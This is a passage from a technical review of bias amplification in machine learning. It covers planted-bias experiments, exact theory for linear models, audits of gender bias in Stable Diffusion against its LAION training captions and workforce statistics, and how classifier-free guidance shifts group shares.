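In their experiments, model size did not affect performance on the rare groups when networks were trained from scratch. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on these groups in two of the four tasks, one using photographs of birds and the other pairs of sentences. On the bird task, the worst-group error of a pretrained ResNet-152 was about 18% lower than that of a pretrained ResNet-18.

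Bachoc and colleagues also found an advantage for larger networks. With one class cut to 1%, a network with about half a million parameters needed 450% more training to reach 90% accuracy on the rare class than to reach it overall. A network with 42 million parameters needed 145% more. But Hermann and colleagues found that adding layers to small, fully connected networks made them rely more on the easier signal. The falling side of the V fits the proposed mechanism, and other experiments support that side. The rising side has no tested explanation, and the results for pretrained models give little reason to expect it in those models.

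### From planted groups to large pretrained models

Hall and colleagues' design has two classes and two artificial groups, and the groups are unusually easy to tell apart. Random class assignment also makes the task harder than usual, because a class of trousers, sandals and bags has no common appearance. Real groups are more numerous, they overlap, and they may be marked only by subtle cues such as a name or a hairstyle. Researchers therefore have to establish case by case whether group or class is easier to recognise. Hall ended the talk by calling for tests with more classes and real-world biases.

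The networks also learned from images that each had one correct label. Biderman and colleagues cite the study as evidence on what drives amplification but note that it covers only classifiers in controlled settings. A language model normally samples its words, so if it had learned only the easy signal, it would tend to reproduce the skew in its data, whereas a classifier would increase it.

Training length differs too. The ResNets trained on each picture 500 times, whereas Biderman and colleagues describe the training of Pythia, a family of language models built for research, as close to a single pass through a massive dataset. A single pass gives a model much less opportunity to memorise individual examples, so if overfitting causes the rising side of the V, the rise may be weaker in such models. The early phase, when ResNets amplified bias most, could matter more, because a language model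 has few repeated chances to learn from rare combinations.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) planted textures in a setup closer to how developers use pretrained models. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, they overlaid a texture on each CIFAR-10 picture and varied how often the texture matched the picture's class. They kept the image networks fixed, including the large pretrained models DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, and trained only a simple classifier on their outputs. They then tested the classifier on pictures whose texture indicated the wrong class.

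| How often texture matched class in training | Test pictures classified by object | Test pictures classified by texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

These are averages over six pretrained networks and a classifier trained directly on the pixels. They measure reliance on the texture, not amplification, but they suggest that a classifier built on a pretrained network can still learn an easy false clue. The planted bias was in the small dataset used for adaptation. To find out whether DINOv2 or OpenCLIP amplifies a bias in its own pretraining data, researchers would have to plant one there and repeat the pretraining.

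## Linear models that can be solved exactly

Experiments with planted biases need a new training run for every setting. For some linear models, researchers can instead derive the result of training mathematically.

Suppose that one feature, *x*, predicts an outcome in two groups. In group A, which supplies 90% of the data, the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of *x*. In group B, which supplies the other 10%, it rises by 2. If *x* averages zero and varies equally in both groups, a least-squares fit that has to use one slope *w* for everyone minimises

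0.9(*w* − 1)² + 0.1(*w* − 2)².

The minimum is at *w* = 1.1. The squared slope error is then 0.01 for group A and 0.81 for group B.

The outputs of this model are no more skewed than its data, since the average outcome and the average prediction are zero in both groups. The groups differ only in how accurate the model is for them. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, define amplification by accuracy gaps of this kind:

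error-gap amplification = (gap in error under one shared model) / (gap in error under separate models).

Both gaps are absolute values. The error is the squared distance between the model's predictions and the true relationship, averaged over possible training sets. Separate models are the baseline because one group may be harder to predict whatever the developer does. The ratio is above 1 when sharing a model widens the gap and below 1 when sharing narrows it.

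Suppose the data cover 90 people in group A and 10 in group B, *x* follows a bell curve with variance 1, and outcomes scatter around the true lines with variance 1. Separate fits have expected errors of 0.011 for group A and 0.125 for group B, a gap of 0.114. The shared fit has a gap of 0.80, so the ratio is about 7. Raising the variance of the scatter to 10 increases the gap between the separate fits to 1.14 but leaves the shared gap at 0.80, so the ratio falls to 0.7. Group B now does better with the shared slope, which comes mostly from group A, because ten observations this noisy are too few to estimate its own slope accurately.

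The ratio can mislead when the separate models are about equally accurate. In one case that Subramonian and colleagues solve, the ratio is *c*/|*c* − 1|, where *c* is the noise in the second group's labels relative to the first's. At *c* = 1 the ratio is infinite because the separate models have no gap, even though the shared model's gap is not unusually large. With one feature for every five samples, the shared model's gap is two thirds of the noise variance.

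### Model size and the penalty

Subramonian and colleagues study ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Ordinary ridge regression has one weight per feature, so the number of features determines the model's size. To vary the size separately, they multiply the features by a fixed random matrix to get *m* new ones, and train one weight for each. This is a neural network with one hidden layer of *m* units, no nonlinear function, and first-layer weights that are random and untrained.

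The calculation is exact in the limit where the numbers of samples, features and parameters grow in fixed proportion. Random variation between training sets then averages out, leaving equations that a computer can solve.

The largest effects occur when a model has just enough parameters to fit every training label, including the noise. Only one setting of the weights does this, and it is usually extreme. In the simplest case, a model trained on one group with ψ parameters per sample has an error proportional to 1/(1 − ψ) as ψ approaches 1 from below. This factor is 10 at ψ = 0.9 and 100 at ψ = 0.99, and it also multiplies any difference between the groups.

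With two groups of equal size, each separate model sees half the data, so it reaches this point at half the model size. The two gaps therefore peak at different model sizes.

| Parameters per sample (both groups together) | Gap under separate models | Gap under a shared model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below 0.5 | about the same as shared | about the same as separate | near 1 |
| 0.5 | peaks | still rising | below 1 |
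| 1 | past its peak | peaks | highest |
| Far above 1 | levels off | levels off | levels off above 1 |

When there are fewer features than samples, the shared model's gap shrinks as the model grows, then levels off. The worst case for large models is having about as many features as samples, where the ratio keeps rising with model size until it levels off far above 1. The groups in these calculations were the same size and had no misleading features, but they differed in their true weights and in how much their features varied.

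Without the random layer, the ratio was above 1 at every number of features the researchers examined. It was especially high when samples greatly outnumbered features, because separate models then leave hardly any gap. The same happens in the one-feature example, where more data makes the separate fits nearly perfect but does not improve the shared one.

The effect of the penalty depends on model size. With three features for every four samples, a very strong penalty brings the ratio to about 1 at any model size, but only because it pushes all predictions towards zero, which leaves each group's error equal to the size of its own signal. As the penalty weakens, the ratio generally rises above 1 for models with more parameters than samples and falls below 1 for models with fewer. It first falls and then rises only in models with about one parameter per sample, where an intermediate penalty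 gives the lowest ratio.

Stopping training early, at time t, has roughly the same effect as a penalty with λ = 1/t. For linear regression, the error under early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error under the matching penalty.

### How well the experiments matched

Subramonian and colleagues checked their formulas on artificial data with 400 samples, running each setting 25 times. The measured gaps and ratios followed the predicted curves closely, although the estimates varied a lot from run to run in settings where the gaps were largest. This confirms that the formulas work at modest sizes, but the check used only data that satisfied the theory's assumptions.

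A harder test used images of handwritten digits, randomly coloured red or green. A small convolutional network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour served as the group. The researchers flipped 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. When they trained a separate network for each colour, there was a clear gap between the groups, because the green network learned from much worse labels. A single network trained on both colours showed little gap, because it could learn the shapes from the red digits and apply them to the green. The theory, which treated flipped labels as noise in a regression, had predicted a ratio below 1 here.

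The match was weaker when they varied the network's width. The shared network's gap shrank and levelled off as predicted, but the gap between separate networks did not shrink. Explaining this result would require dropping the simplifying assumption that red and green digits have the same feature statistics. The digit experiments therefore support the direction of some predictions but not their size.

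### How long the minority has to wait

The formulas above describe the final solution of training. Bachoc and colleagues study how gradient descent reaches it, and how far it is from a solution that ignores the minority altogether.

In the one-feature example, a fit to group A alone gives a slope of 1, and a fit to everyone gives 1.1. For linear regression in general, they prove that the distance between two such solutions is at most

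2 × (largest curvature of the minority's loss / smallest curvature of the majority's loss) × (1 + distance between the majority-only and minority-only solutions).

Curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change, and it grows with the size of the group and the spread of its features. In the example, the bound is 2 × (1/9) × 2 ≈ 0.44, and the actual distance is 0.1. A similar theorem covers nonlinear models if the minority's loss is small enough and the majority's loss has no flat directions near its minima.

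Suppose training starts at a slope of 0. Until the slope reaches 1, every step improves the fit for both groups. Between 1 and 1.1, each step improves the fit for group B but slightly worsens it for group A. If the slope moves at a rate equal to its remaining distance from 1.1, it takes 2.4 units of time to get from 0 to 1 and another 4.6 to cover 99% of the remaining 0.1. Bachoc and colleagues prove more generally that reducing the remaining distance to a fraction *e* of its initial value takes at least ln(1/*e*) divided by the largest curvature of the loss.

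The bound is not specific to minorities, since any gradient descent slows down as it approaches a minimum. It matters here because the model learns the minority's features in this last stretch. A developer who watches only the overall loss would see almost no change and might stop training.

To measure the effect in a real network, the researchers used a two-class version of CIFAR-10 in which the minority made up about 3% of the data. They trained a ResNet-18 on the majority alone, then continued training on all the data. This second stage moved the weights by only 0.6% of their overall size, but it took 469 passes through the data.

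That starting point is deliberately unfavorable. In a related comparison, a network starting from random weights took about 100 passes to reach 99% overall accuracy and 140 to reach 99% on the minority. Starting from the majority-only solution, it took 600. Ordinary training seems to avoid the worst of the delay, but not all of it.

The delay depends on the imbalance. When Bachoc and colleagues cut one CIFAR-10 class to 1% of its usual size, a ResNet-18 needed 292% more training to reach 90% accuracy on that class than to reach 90% overall. The figure was 164% at 10%, 113% at 30% and zero at 80%. On census data where high-income women made up 3% of the training set, a different kind of network needed 416% more training. The increase was only 45% on satellite images with a minority of about the same size, so the delay does not depend only on the minority's share of the data.

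### Misleading features and weak ones

A model can also rely on a feature that is only correlated with the true one, such as the blue background in pictures of boats. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show that linear regression with enough data and no penalty gives the misleading feature no weight on average, because the true feature already explains the label.

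Adding a penalty changes the weights. Suppose the label equals the true feature, and a misleading feature correlates 0.8 with it. With unlimited data and both features scaled to variance 1, ridge regression gives these weights.

| Penalty | Weight on the true feature | Weight on the misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

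Because the penalty is on squared weights, it is smaller for two medium weights than for one large one, so the model spreads its reliance over both features. A very strong penalty shrinks all the weights. Bombari and Mondelli prove, for data with many more samples than features, that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in the range where a stronger penalty still increases reliance on the misleading feature. A developer who tunes the penalty only for accuracy will therefore accept some of this reliance.

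*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* studies classifiers with far more parameters than examples, which can fit all their training labels in many ways. It argues that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. For example, if 900 of 1,000 training examples fit a misleading pattern and 100 go against it, a classifier that uses the misleading feature has to memorise those 100. If noise makes the true feature wrong 16% of the time, a classifier that uses it has to memorise about 160, so training favours the misleading feature. If 200 examples went against the pattern instead of 100, training would favour the true feature.

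The researchers used this count to prove a theorem about linear classifiers that have one true feature, one misleading feature and many pure-noise features. A classifier can use the noise features to memorise training examples, correcting one without affecting others. Memorising makes the weights larger, and gradient descent on such data tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. When the majority outnumbers the minority by at least 2,000 to 1 and the misleading feature is much less noisy than the true one, the classifier gets at least two thirds of some group wrong. If the noise features are removed and the rare groups count for more in training, the error for every group can stay below a quarter.

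Giving rare groups extra weight does not help the larger classifier, because it fits every example and ends up at the same solution. Discarding majority examples helps, because a model that relies on the true feature then has fewer examples to memorise. On the celebrity photographs, the researchers kept only 3.4% of the training data, with all groups equally common. A large network then had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with extra weight on the rare groups. Average error was almost the same for both, at about 11%.

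Leino and colleagues define bias as predicting one class too often overall, and describe how it can arise without a minority or a misleading feature. Even when two classes are equally common, one may have many more weak features (features that are only slightly informative) pointing towards it. With too little data, a linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent gives these features too much weight. Each error is small, but they all favour the same class. In an artificial dataset with 1,000 weak features pointing towards one class, the classifier chose that class about 74% of the time, although it made up half the data.

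The bias depends on the training algorithm as well as the objective. When the researchers fitted the same kind of logistic model with a different optimiser, L-BFGS, the bias was smaller and appeared in fewer datasets. More data also reduced it.

Part of this bias can be removed without losing accuracy. Leino and colleagues removed the features with the least influence on the final layer of an image network that predicted whether celebrities were "attractive". The excess predictions of one class fell from 7.7 points to 0.2, and accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. Results were less consistent on other data, and on one medical dataset the same method reduced the excess only from 23.1 points to 22.6.

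### Agreement with the planted-bias experiments

The error-gap ratio measures something different from the amplification that Hall and colleagues measured with inverted pictures. In their design, the ordinary and inverted groups mirror each other. A network that makes the same mistakes in both has no error gap, however strongly it amplifies the planted bias. Conversely, the one-feature example has a large error gap but no skew in the outputs. The difference in measures also explains why Subramonian and colleagues can find amplification in balanced data without misleading features, where Hall and colleagues found none.

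The theories of misleading features are closer to the planted-bias experiments, and they agree about which features cause problems. In simulations, classifiers with many parameters did worse than small ones on their worst group only if the misleading feature was at least as clear as the true one and the majority was large enough. When the groups were the same size, larger classifiers did better. Bombari and Mondelli likewise found that models relied more on a background when it varied in a few simple patterns. These results fit Hall and colleagues' proposal that networks amplify a bias when the group is easier to recognise than the class.

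The slow learning of minorities and the early overuse of weak features would both make bias strongest early in training, as Hall and colleagues observed. The error-gap ratio, however, starts near 1 and moves away from it as training continues.

The results on regularisation conflict. Hall and colleagues found the least amplification when weight decay was stronger than the value that maximised accuracy. In Bombari and Mondelli's linear model, making the penalty weaker than the value that maximises accuracy reduces reliance on the misleading feature. This may be because Hall and colleagues trained their networks long enough to overfit, which a stronger penalty would limit, whereas the linear result assumes plenty of data.

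None of the theories explains the V-shaped relation between capacity and amplification. The memorisation argument does not explain why large networks amplify more, because the worst group in those experiments did badly at every size when the rare groups had no extra weight.

### From linear models to transformers

In the one-feature example, the unfairness comes from forcing a single slope on both groups. If the model also receives the group as an input and can multiply it by *x*, least squares finds the slopes 1 and 2 exactly, given enough data. A transformer can similarly adjust its predictions to context, so it need not compromise between groups as the single-slope model does when the text makes the group clear and examples are plentiful. It may still rely too much on patterns from the majority when examples are few.

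Even a small amount of nonlinearity can overturn a result that holds for linear models. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on pictures of boats and trucks, and the networks relied on the misleading feature even when trained with almost no penalty. They attribute this to the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies. They prove that a very wide network with a random, fixed first layer makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with an added penalty, which grows as the activation departs from a straight line. In their simulation, the added penalty was about 0.05 for tanh, a common activation, and the model clearly relied on the misleading feature. With a nearly linear activation, the added penalty was about 0.005 and the reliance almost disappeared.

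These networks still do not learn features, because their first layer never changes, whereas a transformer learns features in every layer. Subramonian and colleagues note that models with random features often cannot learn even a single standard unit of a neural network, so nonlinear networks may amplify bias by other mechanisms. They suggest extending the theory to very wide networks whose weights barely change during training, which would add nonlinearity but little feature learning.

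Bachoc and colleagues rely on conditions that are less tied to linear models, and they saw the same delay with the AdamW optimiser and with boosted decision trees. But large networks often have many directions in which the loss is almost flat. A penalty can remove exact flatness, as Bachoc and colleagues point out, but if the remaining curvature is tiny, their bound on the distance between solutions is too loose to be informative.

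Some of the quantities are also hard to define for a language model. "Parameters per sample" could mean per word or per document, and neighbouring words are far from independent. A model trained only once on most of its text may never reach the point of fitting every training example, which is where the ridge results change most sharply. Computing the error-gap ratio would require separate models pretrained on text about each group, but much text concerns several groups at once.

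## Stable Diffusion compared with its training captions

Researchers can rarely compare a large pretrained model with its training data, because developers often keep the data private and nobody has labelled the people in it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, early versions of a text-to-image generator, are exceptions. They learned from the 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the share of women in generated pictures of various occupations with the share in the training pictures. At first the model seemed to amplify bias considerably, but about two thirds of the effect disappeared when they chose training pictures with captions more like their prompts.

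### The first estimate

The researchers chose 62 occupations, from mostly male ones such as engineer to mostly female ones such as dietitian, and put each into four prompts: "A photo of the face of a...", "A portrait photo of a...", "A photo of a... smiling" and "A photo of a... at work". They generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt, or 124,000 for each version of the model. To represent the training data, they searched LAION for captions containing each occupation's name and took 500 per occupation at random.

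A face detector then picked out the images in both sets that showed a single face, and CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, classified each person as looking like a man or a woman. The researchers dropped images where CLIP's confidence was below 90%. In a check on 200 images, 98% of CLIP's labels matched the majority view of seven human raters.

If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images, then

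amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|.

For example, a fall from 30% women to 20% counts as ten points. The average over occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5.

These averages leave out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the generated ones. With the face prompt, 14 of the 62 occupations switched in version 1.4. Women were 30.2% of surgeons in the training images, for example, but 82.5% in the generated ones. The average for the other 48 occupations is 10.24 points. The 2017 measure tracks the share of whichever gender had the majority in training, so it would count the switches as large falls in that share, and including them would lower the average to about 1 point. If only the distance from an even split is counted, including them would raise the average to 10.8.

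### Captions that mention gender

The prompts never mention gender, but 59.5% of the training captions do, through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. Seshadri and colleagues suspected that people mention gender more often when it is unusual for the occupation. For mechanics, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the training images showing women and 30% of those showing men.

This difference alone can look like amplification. Women are 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images, or 176 of every 1,000. Removing the images whose captions mention gender leaves about 56 women and 577 men, which lowers women's share to 8.9%. A model that had learned perfectly which images go with which captions would therefore draw women about 9% of the time when a prompt says only "mechanic". A researcher who compared that with 17.6% would report nearly nine points of amplification, although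 the model had added no bias. Version 1.4 drew women 1.6% of the time with the face prompt, so the captions explain a little over half of the 16-point drop.

The same problem would arise if someone tested a language model only on news-style prompts and compared the results with all of its training text. Removing captions that mention gender reduced average amplification from 12.57 points to 8.66.

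Captions also differ from prompts in what they describe. Randomly chosen captions containing "president" referred to the heads of a local business association, a cricket board and a basketball team's operations, while the model usually drew someone who looked like a national leader. The researchers therefore used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, to pick the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. They avoided CLIP because Stable Diffusion reads its prompts through it, and CLIP's biases could have affected the choice of captions. This selection raised the average similarity between captions and prompts from 0.385 to 0.704, where 1 is the maximum.

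| Training images in the comparison | Version 1.4, all prompts | Version 1.4, face prompt | Version 1.4, portrait prompt | Version 1.5, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.97 |
| Captions similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.59 |

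The model and its pictures are the same in every row for a given version. Only the training images change.

### Captions as prompts

Seshadri and colleagues also removed the mismatch between prompts and training captions by using the captions as prompts and generating ten images from each. Average amplification was then only 0.68 points.

That figure is low partly because many of the captions specify a gender. The model depicted the specified gender 98.41% of the time, which left little room for amplification. Captions that did not mention gender are a better test of how the model chooses one, and amplification for these averaged 2.05 points. Both averages were significantly above zero.

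The 2.05-point figure may understate amplification for bare prompts. A caption without gender words can still indicate gender by describing clothes, a beard or an activity, while "A photo of the face of a mechanic" gives the model almost no such information. Seshadri and colleagues therefore treat the result as a lower bound.

The mismatch may also have affected an earlier claim of amplification. In *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) compared version 1.5 with 1.8 million LAION images covering more than 150 occupations. They found that the model amplified the gender bias for 56% of the occupations, roughly reproduced it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. They used CLIP to select training images by how well the picture itself matched the prompt. This can find relevant images whose captions never name the occupation, but it doesn't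 exclude images whose captions mention gender. *How I Met Your Bias* avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate a LAION baseline and reports only how the bias for "lawyer" changes with the sampling settings.

### What remains

With both restrictions on the captions, the averages in version 1.4 were significantly different from zero for the portrait prompt (8.72 points) and the "at work" prompt (4.05), but not for the face prompt (1.11) or the smiling prompt (3.06). The differences that remained could be real amplification or some mismatch that the researchers did not remove. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the share of women in the images. Women were 29.2% of the attorneys in the training images, but the model drew them in 9.4% of its portraits of attorneys and 65.1% of its pictures of attorneys at work.

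Another possible source is the text encoder, the part of CLIP that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. OpenAI trained CLIP separately and has not released its training data, and Stable Diffusion's developers left the encoder unchanged when they trained the rest of the model. Some of the bias in the pictures may therefore come from data outside LAION. Friedrich and colleagues found gender stereotypes in CLIP, which placed pictures of men closer to pictures of engineering and pictures of women closer to pictures of caregiving. But they tested CLIP's image encoder, and Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. *Generated Bias* (2024) proposes a way to measure the bias that enters at the diffusion stage, where the model turns random noise into a picture, which could help separate that bias from the text encoder's.

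Removing text altogether gives a cleaner comparison, though with much simpler models. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* trained diffusion models on labelled photographs of celebrities and of clothes, without captions or prompts, and compared 10,000 generated images with real images held back from training. For attributes that are either present or absent, the average shift was as low as 0.71 percentage points for the celebrities and 0.98 for the clothes. For attributes that vary by degree, it was at least 3.25 and 4.73 points. Many images lie near the labelling software's cut-off for these attributes, so a slight change in appearance can change many labels. The shifts were mostly small, but the averages ignore direction, so they don't show whether the models amplified or reduced the biases in their data.

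A larger study of LAION leaves the same question open. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a smaller collection of the same kind. For more than 2,000 words describing people, they calculated how often pictures with that word in the caption showed women. They then generated 100 pictures for each word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A straight-line fit based on the share of women in LAION-400M explained 64% of the variation between words in the share of women generated by version 1.1, and 63% for version 1.4.

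Girrbach and colleagues point out that the remaining third or so of the variation could also come from indirect associations between words or from nonlinear effects of the data, so it is not a measure of amplification. A close fit does not rule out amplification either. If a model moved every word's share 20% further from an even split, the results would fit a straight line perfectly, and the exaggeration would show in the slope but not in the percentage of variation explained. The comparison also includes captions that mention gender, so even the slope would need the correction that Seshadri and colleagues made.

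People do write short prompts, and someone who asks version 1.4 for the face of a mechanic will still get a man almost every time, even though about one in six training images of mechanics shows a woman. As a remedy, Seshadri and colleagues recommend rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use. If no caption for a mechanic mentioned gender, the fair baseline for the word "mechanic" alone would rise from about 9% women to 17.6%, but the model would have fewer examples to learn the meaning of "female mechanic" from.

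### Comparisons with the workforce

Many audits skip the training data and compare generated pictures with employment statistics. The gap they measure has two parts:

output − workforce = (output − training data) + (training data − workforce).

Only the first part can be amplification by the model.

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, a comparison of four Stable Diffusion generations, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations and compared them with workforce figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They call the whole gap between the two amplification. The next table puts some of those workforce figures beside Seshadri and colleagues' results for version 1.5 with the face prompt.

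| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women in LAION training images | Women in generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 4% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Pilot | 9% | 30.4% | 20.9% |
| Chief executive | 31% | 15.0% | 1.4% |
| Scientist | 48% | 33.4% | 23.0% |

Women's share of the model's images is 12 percentage points above their share of the workforce for pilots and 30 points below it for chief executives. Compared with the training images, women's share falls by 9 to 14 points in each of the four occupations, though these falls still include the effect of captions that mention gender. Most of the variation in the workforce gaps therefore comes from LAION, which has a higher share of women among mechanics and pilots than the US workforce, and a lower share among chief executives and scientists. The direction of the gap can also depend on the baseline. When the prompt asked for a scientist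 at work, version 1.5 drew women 45.3% of the time, slightly below their share of the workforce but 12 points above their share of the training images.

Gupta and Brown found that the models underrepresented women by an average of 27.1 points in version 1.5, 27.6 in version 2.1, 31.2 in SDXL and 20.4 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. By this standard, the newest model is the least biased of the four, but it is about as far from an even split as version 1.5 (29.1 points compared with 28.9). Because the developers changed both the design and the training between generations, the comparison cannot show which change mattered.

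The way the pictures were labelled may also affect the results. Gupta and Brown report that 76% to 83% of the teachers drawn by the three older models were men. Seshadri and colleagues found that version 1.5, one of those three, drew women in 58% to 87% of its pictures of teachers, depending on the prompt. The two studies used different prompts and labelling methods. Gupta and Brown's software assigned a gender to every picture, whereas Seshadri and colleagues kept only pictures with a single face and a confident label. Gupta and Brown checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with the software on 48, so labelling errors may not account for the whole difference.

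Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, also define amplification relative to the US workforce. They tested five newer models on 365 occupations and counted a bias as amplified if an occupation's majority gender had a larger share of the pictures than of the workforce. Flux, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, amplified the bias in 74% of occupations, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did so in 62%. Both models amplified the bias more often in occupations with mostly male workers.

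Results can differ when generated images are compared with another country's workforce. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with German employment statistics and found no increase in gender bias. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five models showed a larger share of women than in the German workforce. The comparison is rough because the official categories did not match the 151 occupations in the prompts. Some of the German prompts also used the feminine form of the occupation, such as "Buchhalterin" for a female accountant, which would raise the share of women if the comparison included those images.

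Stable Diffusion 3 Medium appears in all three audits. One found that it underrepresents women by an average of 20 points, another that it exaggerates the majority in 62% of occupations, and the third that it adds no bias. The audits used different prompts, occupations and statistics, so these results need not conflict. To find out whether the model amplified bias in its training data, researchers would need to know the gender shares in the training images whose captions resemble their prompts.

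## Depth, guidance and sampling in image generators

A user can change the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures without retraining the model, by altering the settings that control how it turns noise into an image. Seshadri and colleagues treated each version as having one fixed level of bias when they compared its pictures with its training data. The network's architecture may also matter, but the evidence for that comes from much smaller generators.

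### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, a developer adds random noise to pictures, in amounts from barely visible to overwhelming, and teaches a network to predict the noise. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes a little of that noise, and repeats this for perhaps 50 steps. The sampler is the rule for how much noise to remove at each step and whether to add some fresh noise.

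With exact estimates and very small steps, this procedure would reproduce any skew in the training pictures. In practice, most text-to-image systems add a method called classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developer deletes the caption from some examples at random, so the same network learns to remove noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation, the network makes both estimates and the program combines them:

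guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt).

The number w is the guidance scale. At 0 the program ignores the prompt, and at 1 it uses the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Above 1 it overshoots, moving away from what the model would have drawn with no prompt. According to the overview *Generative Models* (2026), this makes pictures fit the prompt better but reduces their diversity. (Some papers, including Ho and Salimans's, subtract 1 from the scale, so that 0 means no guidance. Here 1 always means that guidance is off.)

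Default guidance scales are well above 1. They are 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, a 2025 version of Flux.

### What guidance should do to a skew

In the idealised version, guidance makes a picture x appear with probability proportional to p(x) · p(prompt | x)^w. The second factor measures how well the picture fits the prompt, and raising it to a power favours the pictures that fit best. If all pictures of the same group fit the prompt equally well, Bayes' rule gives each group a share proportional to

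p(a | prompt)^w · p(a)^(1−w),

where p(a) is group a's share of the pictures that the model makes without a prompt.

Suppose that men and women are equally common without a prompt, so the p(a) factors cancel, and that 70% of the pictures for "programmer" show men when guidance is off. At w = 3, men get a weight of 0.7³ = 0.343 and women 0.3³ = 0.027, so men's share rises to about 93%. A language model that gave "he" a probability of 70% would reach the same figure at a temperature of one third. Ho and Salimans wanted an effect like that of a lower temperature, because the obvious ways of lowering it in a diffusion model, such as reducing the noise, produce blurry pictures.

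The result changes if the groups are not equally common overall. In the next table, men make up 70% of images for the prompt with guidance off, while their share without a prompt varies.

| Men without a prompt | Men at w = 1 | Men at w = 3 | Men at w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 70% | 85% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 44% | 7% |

In the last row, men make up a smaller share of programmers than of the pictures the model generates without a prompt. Guidance exaggerates that difference, turning a male majority into a small minority. According to the formula, guidance moves each group's share away from its share without a prompt, not away from an even split.

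Real samplers only approximate the distribution in the formula. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two network estimates need not correspond to any probability of the prompt given the picture. Samplers also apply guidance separately at each noise level, and following the adjusted estimates from level to level does not generally lead to that distribution. Pictures within a group also differ in how well they fit a prompt, so a group can gain simply because it contains more of the best-fitting pictures.

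### Guidance turned off and on

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison with training data in a small experiment in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. They coloured handwritten digits red or green, with the digits standing for occupations and the colours for gender. The share of red rose evenly from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, and the two colours were equally common overall. They then trained a diffusion model to draw whichever digit they requested.

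With guidance off, the shares of red differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points. The gap widened as guidance increased, with about two thirds of the change occurring between the two lowest guidance scales. The formula also predicts a large early change, because a share soon approaches 0% or 100% and can then change little. Given the balance of colours in the data, guidance should have left a share of 50% red unchanged, but the unchanged share was 45%.

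Kim and colleagues tested what determines the direction of the shift by using an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier scores how well a noisy picture fits the requested digit. They trained one classifier on the original digits and another on a set with the colours reversed. The same diffusion model shifted in opposite directions under the two classifiers. Guidance therefore usually increases the majority's share only because the guidance signal usually has the same bias as the model.

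Kim and colleagues also used classifiers to guide a model trained on celebrity photographs. Across guidance scales from 0 to 13, the share of women varied by 20.6 points when they requested smiling faces and by 39.2 points when they requested blond hair. Amplification accounts for only part of these ranges. At a scale of 0 the request has no effect, and nearly all the blond people in the dataset are women, so the share of women has to rise a lot just to match the data. When the researchers retrained the classifier to respond similarly to men and women, the range for blond hair fell to 12.4 points. That correction probably removes some of the skew in the training data as well as any amplification.

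The researchers could not compare the text-to-image results with training data because the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 have not released theirs. The researchers measured how the share of women changed between a low and a high guidance scale, using four prompts for each of 25 occupations. The scales were 1.5 and 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 3, and 1.0 and 5.0 for FLUX.2.

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
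|---|---|---|
| Prompts for mostly male occupations where men's share rose | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Prompts for mostly female occupations where women's share rose | 70.8% | 39.6% |
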